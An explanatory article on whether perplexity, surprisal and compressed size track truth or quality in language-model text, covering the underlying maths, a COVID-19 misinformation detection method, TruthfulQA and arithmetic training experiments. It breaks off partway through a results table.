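# Whether perplexity and compressibility track truth and quality in language model text

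## What perplexity, surprisal and compressed size measure

Perplexity, surprisal, entropy and compressed size measure how predictable a text is, either to a language model or to a compression program. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Researchers can also use the probabilities to score an existing text. Its perplexity is low if the model gave nearly every word a high probability, and high if many words were unlikely. The calculation needs little computing power and no human judge.

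Researchers and companies therefore use such scores to flag false claims, find statements that a chatbot has made up, choose between models, select web pages for training and judge writing. Each of these uses assumes that predictability can stand in for truth or quality. This is partly plausible because models learn from very large collections of text. If people write true and competent sentences more often than false and clumsy ones, the true and competent ones should get higher probabilities. But a popular misconception is also easier to predict than a new discovery.

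Information theory doesn't settle whether perplexity and compressibility track truth or quality, because it deliberately leaves out meaning. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. He was concerned with how probable the selection was, and called its meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Few readers would judge the merit of prose by this standard. Shannon's two extremes of redundancy in English prose were Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, at the high end and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* at the low end.

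### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it in its context:

$$s(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its total surprisal is the sum of their surprisals.

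Longer texts always have lower probabilities, so a fair comparison between texts needs an average per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i)} = p(x_1, \dots, x_N)^{-1/N}$$

Here is the calculation for a text of four tokens.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability of the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
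| Second | 0.25 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 3 | 1/128 |

The total is 7 bits, the average is 1.75 bits per token, and the perplexity is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. The fourth root of 128 gives the same number. Many papers use natural logarithms and powers of *e* instead, which changes the surprisals but not the perplexity.

A perplexity of 3.4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* with a language of three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On four blues and a red, the same model would have a perplexity of about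 6.6, much worse than the model that gives all three colours equal probability. The perplexity is high because the model learned from a different mix of colours, not because the text is flawed. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the scoring model, meaning the model whose probabilities enter the formula.

Entropy describes a probability distribution, where surprisal describes a token that has actually occurred. It is the average surprisal to expect before the outcome is known:

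$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If a model gives one candidate for the next token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy at that point is about 0.47 bits. If the unlikely token then appears, its surprisal is 3.3 bits. Entropy can therefore be low where surprisal is high, so a paper's figures for one can't be read as figures for the other.

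Cross-entropy covers the case where the text comes from one distribution, *P*, and the probabilities from another, *Q*:

$$H(P, Q) = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 Q(x)$$

The cross-entropy is never smaller than the entropy of the source distribution *P*, and the two are equal only when the model's distribution matches *P*. Nobody knows the true distribution behind human writing, so researchers estimate the cross-entropy by averaging a model's surprisal over a sample of real text. That average is the logarithm of the perplexity and the quantity that training reduces, so papers report it as "loss", "log-perplexity" or "bits per token".

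Dividing by the number of tokens makes perplexity depend on how a model splits text. Suppose that one model treats a word as a single token with probability 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens with probabilities 1/8 and 1/2. The word has a surprisal of 4 bits under both models, but the first model's perplexity on it is 16 and the second's is 4. *Ask a Local* (2025), a method for finding false statements in generated text, avoids this distortion by keeping only the highest perplexity among a word's tokens, since the end of a word is usually easy to predict once its beginning is known. In a comparison of 19 models on a standard Wikipedia test set, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that differences in how models split text could shift perplexity by as much as 21.6%. Jurafsky and Martin treat two perplexities as comparable only if the models share an identical vocabulary.

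### Why prediction is compression

Two parties who share a good predictor of text can send each other shorter messages. This link between prediction and compression predates language models by decades. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess, which left 40 letters. He argued that this reduced text holds as much information as the original, because an "identical twin" of the guesser could restore the passage by making the same correct guess at each dash.

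Shannon estimated from such experiments that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader knows the previous hundred letters, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. He also noted that people generally guessed somewhat less well with newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry. Predictability therefore varied with subject and style, without any difference in accuracy or merit to explain it.

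An arithmetic coder uses a language model in place of the twin. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, divides that share in the same way among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. In the four-token example, the interval shrinks to a half, an eighth, a sixteenth and finally 1/128 of its original length. The coder then writes, in binary, a number inside the last interval. The number needs one more digit for each halving of the interval, so an interval of 1/128 takes about 7. To recover the text, a second machine runs the same model, makes the same divisions and, at each step, picks the token whose share contains the number.

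The length of the final interval is the probability of the text, so the number of digits is the text's total surprisal, apart from rounding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) puts the excess at less than two bits for a whole text if the arithmetic is exact. Adding up the surprisals therefore gives the compressed size without running the coder, as *Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out. This also means that training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

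The equivalence also works in reverse. Any compressor implicitly assigns every text a probability of 2^(−L), where L is the compressed length in bits, so the compressed size is the text's total surprisal under some model, possibly a very crude one.

### gzip, and the direction of the ratio

The compressor most often used in this research is gzip, a general-purpose program from the early 1990s. It has no knowledge of any language and can exploit only repetition and uneven letter counts. It replaces a string that repeats one from the previous 32 kilobytes with a short reference to the earlier copy, then gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes. A large language model can encode the last word of "the capital of France is Paris" in almost no bits, but gzip saves nothing on that word unless "Paris" has already occurred nearby. If the text has mentioned Lyon several times and not Paris,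 "the capital of France is Lyon" compresses better than the true sentence.

Delétang and colleagues measured the gap on a billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The results below give the compressed size as a share of the original, as they reported it, followed by the inverse, the original size divided by the compressed size.

| Compressor | Compressed size as a share of the original | Original size divided by compressed size |
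|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3% | 3.1 |
| gzip, in pieces of 2,048 bytes | 48.1% | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta), in pieces of 2,048 bytes | 8.9% | 11.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B (Google DeepMind), in pieces of 2,048 bytes | 8.3% | 12.0 |

These figures exclude the size of the models. Including Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would make the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original. That is a serious objection to using the model to store files, but it hardly matters for measuring how predictable a text is. In the same study, a small model trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its size but more than doubled the size of photographs. Material that resembles the training data gets a lower score than material that doesn't, regardless of quality.

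gzip has its own dependence on circumstances. As the first two rows of the table show, the same text compresses much less well in short pieces, because there is less earlier text to refer back to. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, who use gzip to compare human and machine writing, restricted one of their comparisons to documents of 466 to 489 words for this reason. They also compressed random strings of words as a benchmark, and these came out as the least compressible texts of all. Anyone who reads low compressibility as a sign of richness has to reckon with the fact that word salad scores best. Hadad and colleagues present their measures as descriptions of structure and decline to treat the accompanying diversity statistics as proxies for quality.

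Papers define "compression ratio" in two opposite ways. Delétang and colleagues, Hadad and colleagues, and Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) divide the compressed size by the original size, so a low number means predictable text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, the paper by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives typical values of about 0.33 for gzip and 0.1 for language models. Guo and colleagues divide the original size by the compressed size. From here on, "compression ratio" has this second meaning, so a higher ratio means more repetitive or more predictable text, and the values of 0.33 and 0.1 become roughly 3 and 10.

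### Whose text, and whose probabilities

Papers apply these formulas in several distinct situations, and a low number means something different in each.

When a model scores its own output, it uses the probabilities with which it produced the answer, so low surprisal means that it gave this wording a much higher probability than the alternatives. Researchers read this as confidence, but it is partly an effect of the settings. A chatbot that always picks the most probable next token will produce text with low surprisal on any subject, including subjects its training data barely covered. Surprisal also depends on how many ways an answer can be worded. If a correct answer has five natural phrasings, each may get only a modest probability. Semantic entropy is meant to correct for this by grouping answers by meaning.

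In other studies, a separate model scores text that a person or another model wrote. The score then reflects how closely the text resembles the scoring model's training data, not how sure the writer was. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026), a survey for telecommunications engineers, describes how a receiver without a copy of the original message can detect garbled text by computing the perplexity of what arrived. The survey recommends this only as a supporting check, because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning. For example, the check would miss a request for a flight to Montreal that arrived as a request for a flight to Toronto. *Ask a Local* scores the same text with several specialised models and looks for hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements by a language model, in places where the models' perplexities diverge.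 Scores from gzip also belong to this group, with gzip serving as a very simple scoring model.

The oldest use of these measures is to compare models on a fixed text. Jurafsky and Martin report results for three models trained on 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used no context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two. Guo and colleagues tested five more recent models on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and found compression ratios from 6.9, for the smaller of the two GPT-2 models tested, to 9.3, for Mistral 7B. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also compares models on fixed collections of outside text. These comparisons all treat the text as the standard and count low perplexity as a sign of a better model.

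These situations are easy to confuse. Better models have lower perplexity on Wikipedia, but this is a comparison between models and doesn't imply that, of two sentences, the one with lower perplexity is more likely to be true. A model's confidence in its own answer also has little to do with how well it predicts someone else's essay.

### What an average hides

Most errors in a text are local. A report can be right in every sentence except the one that gives the dose. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so one such error may barely change it.

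A single wrong token raises perplexity much less in a long text than in a short one. If a model gives 999 tokens of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.999 and the one wrong token a probability of 0.001, the wrong token has a surprisal of almost 10 bits and the others together have about 1.4. The wrong token accounts for 87% of the total surprisal, but the perplexity of the text is only about 1.008, compared with 1.001 if that token had been as predictable as the rest. An error-free text in which every token had a probability of 0.992 would have about the same perplexity. In a ten-token answer, one token at 0.001 and nine at 0.999 give a perplexity of about 2.0.

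One response is to look at tokens individually. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines token-level perplexity as one divided by the token's probability, and prefers it to surprisal because it spikes sharply at an unlikely token. But a single such token can then dominate the average. In the 1,000-token text, the token-level perplexities have a mean of 2.0, and one token contributes half of it. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found the same problem in computer programs, where a few extreme values dominated the measure. Some spikes might mark places that are hard to understand, but others might come from rare names or formatting. The paper advises against combining token-level perplexities directly into one score for a piece of code.

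Another response is to average only over the tokens that matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that Fang and colleagues found that about 9% of tokens in natural text are "key" tokens, and that perplexity on these alone had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They found essentially no correlation for perplexity on the other 91%, which make up most of an ordinary average.

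If a wrong token has low surprisal, averaging surprisal differently won't help detect the error. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) observe that perplexity mixes confidence with correctness, and prove that for a broad class of models, a wrong output can have a log-perplexity close to zero.

### Truth, quality and how to test a score against them

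To test whether a score tracks truth or quality, a study needs to measure truth or quality independently of the score. Studies can check truth against a fact-checker's verdict on a claim or an answer key for a set of questions. Quality has no single equivalent. Some studies collect ratings from human readers. Others use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known solutions. Rinberg and colleagues, for instance, had a model write several answers, kept the most compressible one, and found that this did not make the answers worse on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Studies of training data define quality as usefulness, which they test by training a model on the text and measuring how well it performs. The same text can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Readers may like a fluent, invented biography that fails every fact check, and may dislike an accurate table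 of boiling points because it is dull.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right. The probability that a model gives to a token is not necessarily the probability that a claim is true. After the words "some people believe that the Earth is", a high probability for "flat" is a good forecast of the text even though the Earth is not flat.

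AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the positive cases are three false claims with perplexities of 40, 25 and 12, and the negative cases are two true claims with perplexities of 18 and 10. The false claim has the higher perplexity in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that the score ranks negative cases above positive ones more often than the reverse.

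A score can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that assigns 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1.0, but if half its answers are wrong, a user who took the percentages at face value would be badly misled.

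## Using perplexity to spot false claims about COVID-19

In early 2020, false claims about COVID-19 were circulating widely, but no labelled collection of them existed for training a fact-checking program. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, proposed a method meant to work without one. They reasoned that in a false claim, the subject appears next to words that rarely accompany it in accurate text, so a model trained on accurate text about the subject should give the claim a low probability. For example, after the words "5G communication transmits", a model gave "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002, which are surprisals of about 0.5 and 12.3 bits.

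### From evidence to a threshold

The scoring model was the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Its training data predates the pandemic, so Lee and colleagues had to supply it with facts about COVID-19. For each claim, a program searched a collection of documents for sentences that shared words with the claim and kept the ten best matches. For medical claims, the collection held 59,000 scholarly articles on coronaviruses. For political claims, it held the background material that journalists at the fact-checking site Politifact had gathered, without their verdicts.

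A filter then removed questions, exact copies of the claim, statements by whoever made the claim, and quotations from unreliable speakers such as social media posters. The three best remaining sentences became the evidence. Lee and colleagues pooled the evidence for all the claims and trained GPT-2 further on it, still using next-token prediction. They then computed each claim's perplexity under the tuned model and classed the claim as false if it exceeded a threshold.

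The true claim that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets had a perplexity of 5.8, while the false claim that 5G helps it spread had a perplexity of 178.2. Among the 27 such examples in the paper's appendix, every false claim scored at least 42.0 and every true claim at most 26.5. Scores separated true and false claims much less clearly in the full test sets. The method also needed some labeled data, because Lee and colleagues used claims with known verdicts to set the threshold. They split each test set into four parts and obtained thresholds between 15 and 24. Even a threshold of 24 would misclassify two of the true claims in the appendix.

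### A comparison with always answering "false"

The medical test set had 142 claims, 101 of them false, with labels from sources such as the World Health Organization. The political set had 340 claims from Politifact, 263 of them false. A program that answers "false" every time would therefore be right on 71% of the medical claims and 77% of the political ones, though Lee and colleagues didn't report these scores.

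| Measure | Medical claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, perplexity method | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy, always "false" (own calculation) | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| F1 on false claims, perplexity method | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| F1 on false claims, always "false" (own calculation) | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| Average F1 over both classes, perplexity method | 69.8% | 58.8% |
| Average F1 over both classes, always "false" (own calculation) | 41.6% | 43.6% |

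F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall, the share of false claims that are flagged. The medical set has 142 claims, of which 101 are false. Labeling every claim false therefore gives a precision of 101/142 and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 2 × 101 / (142 + 101), or 83.1%.

The perplexity method got about six more medical claims right than always answering "false" would, and about ten fewer political ones. It did carry some information, because it labelled some of the true claims correctly, which always answering "false" never does. The average F1 over both classes reflects this. But the paper's favourable comparison with trained fact-checking systems on the medical claims means little, because those systems had accuracies of 42.3% to 64.8%, all lower than always answering "false" would achieve.

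Two choices make even the small gain on medical claims uncertain. Lee and colleagues tried six training lengths, from one to 20 passes over the evidence, and reported the one with the best results, so the advantage of six claims might not hold on new claims. They also labelled unverifiable claims false, including the claim that the virus would die off when temperatures rose in spring. High perplexity on such a claim counted as a success before anyone knew whether the claim was false. A claim can also become false while its perplexity stays the same. The statement that there was no vaccine was labelled true, with a perplexity of 8.4, but was out of date by the end of the year.

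### Evidence, wording and topic

The perplexity of a claim under the tuned model depends partly on how closely the claim resembles the evidence, whether or not the evidence supports it. For the false claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms, the best match in the scholarly articles was a sentence saying there was no evidence that it does. Training the model on that sentence makes the claim's words more predictable. Lee and colleagues identified this as a source of errors.

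Wording and rare words also affect perplexity. A false claim about treating COVID-19 with mustard patches and goose fat had a perplexity of 200.5, but a true sentence about goose fat would also contain unusual words. One true political claim had an extremely high perplexity because it was a sarcastic, misspelled social media comment about the company "Oscar Helth". Official health advice tends to use stock phrases, and "COVID-19 spreads from person to person" had the lowest perplexity in the appendix, 3.4.

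The follow-up paper, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2021), makes it possible to estimate how much the evidence contributed. The researchers placed the evidence before the claim instead of training the model on it, and used two, 10 or 50 labelled claims to set the threshold. They enlarged the medical set to 172 claims and added FEVER, a set of claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. This time they also reported a baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. With 50 labelled claims, the small GPT-2 scored 74.7% on the medical set, against a baseline of 58.7%, and 67.5% on FEVER, against 50%. On the political claims it again scored below the baseline, with 73.6% against 77.4%.

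When they removed the evidence, the largest GPT-2's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 56.7% on FEVER, but only from 78.2% to 73.4% on the medical claims. The model therefore kept about three quarters of its medical gain over the constant answer, although its training data contained nothing about COVID-19. General medical information in that data may explain part of this, since a model can assign a low probability to a bleach cure without having seen any text about the new virus. Differences in style between myths and official advice could explain the rest.

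### Comparing two versions of one sentence

A perplexity threshold applies the same cutoff to sentences about different things. The true sentence "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" has a perplexity of 96.74 under the untuned GPT-2, four times that of a true sentence about Beyoncé's fame. It makes more sense to compare it with the false version, "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases", which has a perplexity of 201.10.

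If two sentences of *N* tokens differ only at position *k*, where one has *a* and the other *b*, the difference in their average surprisal is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[s(a) - s(b) + \sum_{i>k}\big(s(x_i \mid \dots a \dots) - s(x_i \mid \dots b \dots)\big)\right]$$

Everything before position *k* cancels out, including the topic and any rare words, leaving the surprisal of the changed word and its effect on the words after it. In the hand-washing pair, the difference is about 1.06 bits per token, which over eight tokens (seven words and a full stop) makes the true sentence about 350 times as probable as the false one. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* uses such pairs as a test and counts a model as correct if it gives the right version the lower perplexity.

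Even when claims are compared in pairs, a model could prefer "prevents the spread" just because it is a common phrase. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 models that had only been pretrained for this kind of confusion. They used 154 English sentence pairs, each describing one possible event and one impossible event. In some pairs, the possible ending was off-topic and the impossible one was on-topic. For example, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". On these pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. More frequent words also had an advantage. In a separate series of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither larger size nor longer training brought the results on these pairs above chance.

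The method also handles negation poorly. In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues added a negated copy of every medical claim and reversed its label. With a threshold set using two labelled claims, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%. Guessing would give 50%, since half the claims in the enlarged set are false. Negation did change the perplexity, by 122 on average, but a single threshold mostly failed to put the two versions of a claim on the correct sides.

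A newer approach keeps the statement fixed and changes what comes before it. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) puts introductions such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:" before the same statement, and uses the model's probabilities in each case as evidence of whether it is true. Because the statement's wording doesn't change, the effects of its length and rare words should largely cancel out. However, the model's training data can still contain the misconception being tested.

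### Surprisal and contradiction

In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the idea that a statement should be surprising if it conflicts with the evidence. They gave four models of three to four billion parameters pairs of sentences, a premise and a second sentence, joined in the form "Since …, therefore …". They then averaged the surprisal of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the second sentence. Half the pairs in each test set were contradictory.

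| Test pairs | Number of pairs | AUROC across the four models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 1,000 | 0.67–0.70 | 61.5–64.3% |
| Simple statements about where people are | 120 | 0.56–0.87 | 54.2–72.5% |
| Facts about capitals, languages and software | 300 | 0.98–1.00 | 83–100% |

The nearly perfect results in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the second sentence in the pairs without a contradiction repeats the premise word for word, and a model can predict a repetition without comparing meanings. The captions, which people wrote freely, are a better test. They show a real correlation, but it is too weak to judge individual sentences reliably. In a sample where 31% of caption pairs were contradictory, accuracy was about 71%, compared with 69% for always answering "no contradiction". For one model, "kitchen" was also among the least surprising words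 in "John is in the kitchen" when the premise was that John is not in the kitchen.

One of the paper's examples shows how strongly the score depends on the premise. With no premise, "Brasília" has a surprisal of 18.1 as the capital of Malta, and the correct answer, "Valletta", has 0.16. If the premise states that the capital is Brasília, the surprisal of "Valletta" rises to 12.8. The true sentence then has high surprisal because it conflicts with a false premise. Without a premise, surprisal also separated true from false capitals well at a suitable threshold. These conditions are favourable because the facts are well known, the sentences share a template, and only one word changes.

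### Familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths

A language model can easily predict a misconception that is widely repeated in its training data, or a false rule that the data follows consistently. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that has a high likelihood under the training distribution, and presents 817 questions written to elicit such answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

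In the multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each true and false reference answer and measured the true answers' share of the total probability. No model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This suggests that the larger models had learned the misconceptions as well as the facts. But Lin and colleagues had discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so although the results show that predictable falsehoods exist, they can't be used to estimate how common they are.

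These results are out of date. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models come close to the human baseline on a revised version of the benchmark with two answers per question. They also found that the wording of the answers partly reveals which ones are true. A simple classifier using only six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. A probability score can therefore do better or worse on this benchmark for reasons unrelated to truth.

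Outside the benchmark, probability seems to follow familiarity more closely than truth. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compared statements about city locations, medical uses and word definitions. Models generally gave the key words of both true and false statements higher probabilities than those of fictional or artificially constructed ones. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues used low perplexity to pick believable false statements for a test set. They note that a niche true fact can have high perplexity if the model hasn't learned it.

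Whether false text has higher or lower perplexity than true text can also depend on who wrote it. In *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (2025), human-written real news had lower perplexity than human-written fake news, as Lee and colleagues would have predicted. Among articles generated by language models, however, the fake ones had lower perplexity than the real ones. A perplexity threshold tuned on human-written misinformation would therefore tend to favour machine-written misinformation.

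*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that perplexity did not predict factual accuracy in text that models generated on scientific topics from Wikipedia. Models trained with differential privacy often produced text with lower perplexity than a model trained without it, but their text was less accurate on average.

High perplexity can also be a sign of originality. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) analysed more than two million research papers that appeared after the scoring models' training data ended. It treats high perplexity in an abstract as a sign of a new idea, whereas the COVID-19 method would have classed the same abstract as false.

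## Training small models on true and false arithmetic

Researchers who study real claims have trouble separating truth from familiarity, because they don't control how often each claim appears in a model's training text. They can control this by training a model from scratch. If true and false answers are equally common in the training text and have the same format, any difference in the probabilities the model assigns them must come from something other than frequency or format.

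Compressibility might connect low surprisal with truth in a way that doesn't depend on repetition. The correct answers to a set of algebra problems all follow from the same few rules, but a learner has to memorise careless mistakes one at a time because they follow no rule. A learner that seeks the shortest description of its data should therefore favour the correct answers, even though nothing in the data marks them as correct. This argument is weaker when the false answers also follow a short rule.

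### The argument from description length

The argument comes from the minimum description length principle, a theory of how to learn from data. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the principle broadly holds that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, contrasts a sequence that repeats 0001 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print, with a sequence of 10,000 coin tosses, for which the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. In the simplest version of the principle, a description has two parts, and the learner picks the hypothesis *H* that gives the data *D* the smallest total:

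$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis, which is the total surprisal of the data under it. For points on a graph, a curve through every point leaves no errors to record but takes many numbers to describe, while a straight line takes few numbers but may leave large errors. A curve of intermediate complexity often gives the smallest total.

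Suppose that a text contains 5,000 problems, each with one wrong answer drawn at random from 16 possibilities. Recording the wrong answers takes 4 bits per problem, or 20,000 bits. If the rules of algebra take 1,000 bits to state, those 1,000 bits are enough to produce all 5,000 correct answers. But if every wrong answer follows from one false rule, that rule may also take about 1,000 bits, and the correct answers then compress no better than the wrong ones. If there are two false rules and a coin toss decides which one applies to each problem, recording the tosses takes an extra bit per problem, or 5,000 bits. On this argument, correct answers should have a compression advantage when the errors are inconsistent with one another.

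*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a standard proof that a short rule that fits enough examples is probably close to the right one. A rule that fails on 10% of problems has a chance of 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion, of fitting 200 random examples. At most 2^k rules have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer, which is about a million rules for 20 bits, so the chance that any rule this short and this bad fits all 200 examples is below one in a thousand. The proof assumes that the examples come from the correct rule. If they came from someone who always misapplied the same law of algebra, the learner would arrive at the faulty law just as reliably. Grünwald counts it as an advantage of the minimum description length principle that it makes sense whether or not a "true" model exists.

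It is less clear that neural networks minimise description length. Their size is fixed in advance, and ordinary training reduces the surprisal of the data without an explicit penalty for complicated hypotheses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) argues that networks nevertheless tend towards simple functions, as a two-part code would, and that the patterns they use depend on the amount of training data. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 4 bits per problem shortens the total description only when there are more than 250 problems.

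Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, estimate how much a network had to learn without describing its parameters. They have the network predict each block of training labels before it trains on them, and add up the surprisal. They then subtract the surprisal that the finished network gives to the same labels. On two sets of labelled images, this estimate tracked the gap between performance on training images and on new ones, with correlations above 0.9. Yang and colleagues nonetheless say it is debated whether arguments from simplicity apply to networks large enough to memorise their training data.

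### A text that contradicts itself

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is the most direct test of the argument. Krestnikov trained small language models on problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. The main training text had 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

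One version of the text contained random errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a random error might change the last step to 2x + 11. The other version contained coherent errors, which broke the same law in the same way in every problem of a given type. One false rule multiplied out brackets as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 for the same example. A model can learn this rule and apply it to new problems, just as it can with the correct rule.

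The four main models had 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, used a design similar to GPT-2's, and processed text one character at a time. Krestnikov usually trained each model four times from different random starting points. In a second training text, called "standard", each problem had only one solution, which was correct half the time. Later experiments used models of up to 3.08 billion parameters with the design of Qwen3, a more recent model family from Alibaba.

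### Why comparing pairs misleads

Krestnikov first measured the models' preferences by pair accuracy, the percentage of problems for which a model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. Because both solutions are to the same problem, differences between problems don't affect the comparison. A model with no preference between correct and incorrect solutions would seem certain to score 50%.

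When the errors vary, a model can reach a pair accuracy of 100% without any preference for truth. If half of the solutions in the training text are correct, a model that only copies the text's frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5. The other 0.5 is divided among the possible errors, so if a problem has *N* equally likely errors, each gets 0.5/*N*. With two errors, each gets 0.25, and the model rates the correct solution as more likely in every comparison.

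In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov therefore lists all the errors that could have occurred in a problem and adds up their probabilities. The correct solution's share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} p(\text{error}_j)}$$

A model that copies frequencies has a share of 50% for any number of errors, and so does a model that has memorised the one error it saw for each problem. Only a share above 50% shows that a model gives truth more weight than its frequency warrants.

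Krestnikov picked one of *N* false rules at random for each problem, and the experiment shows how far the two measures can diverge. These are the results for the smallest model.

| False rules | Probability of each false answer if the model copied frequencies | Pair accuracy | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
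| 5 | 0.10 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two because the second rule divided the false answers' probability. The correct answer's share did not change. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov presented the rise as evidence that two competing false rules are enough to restore a preference for truth, as the argument from description length implies, but has since withdrawn the claim.

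The falling share in the last column doesn't prove a preference for falsehood either, because a model that can't do the mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers by mistake, and this adds up as the sum includes more wrong answers. Krestnikov checked this with models trained only on correct solutions, whose share should be 100%. With 18 possible errors per problem, it was 99.7% for the model with 86 million parameters but only 64.1% for the one with 3.5 million. These mistakes can therefore explain a share below 50%, but not one above 50%.

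### Random errors and one false rule

On the corrected measure, truth had a small advantage over random errors. The first two results columns below are for the text with two contradictory solutions to each problem, and the last two are for the standard text.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, random errors, standard text | Share, one false rule, standard text |
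|---|---|---|---|---|
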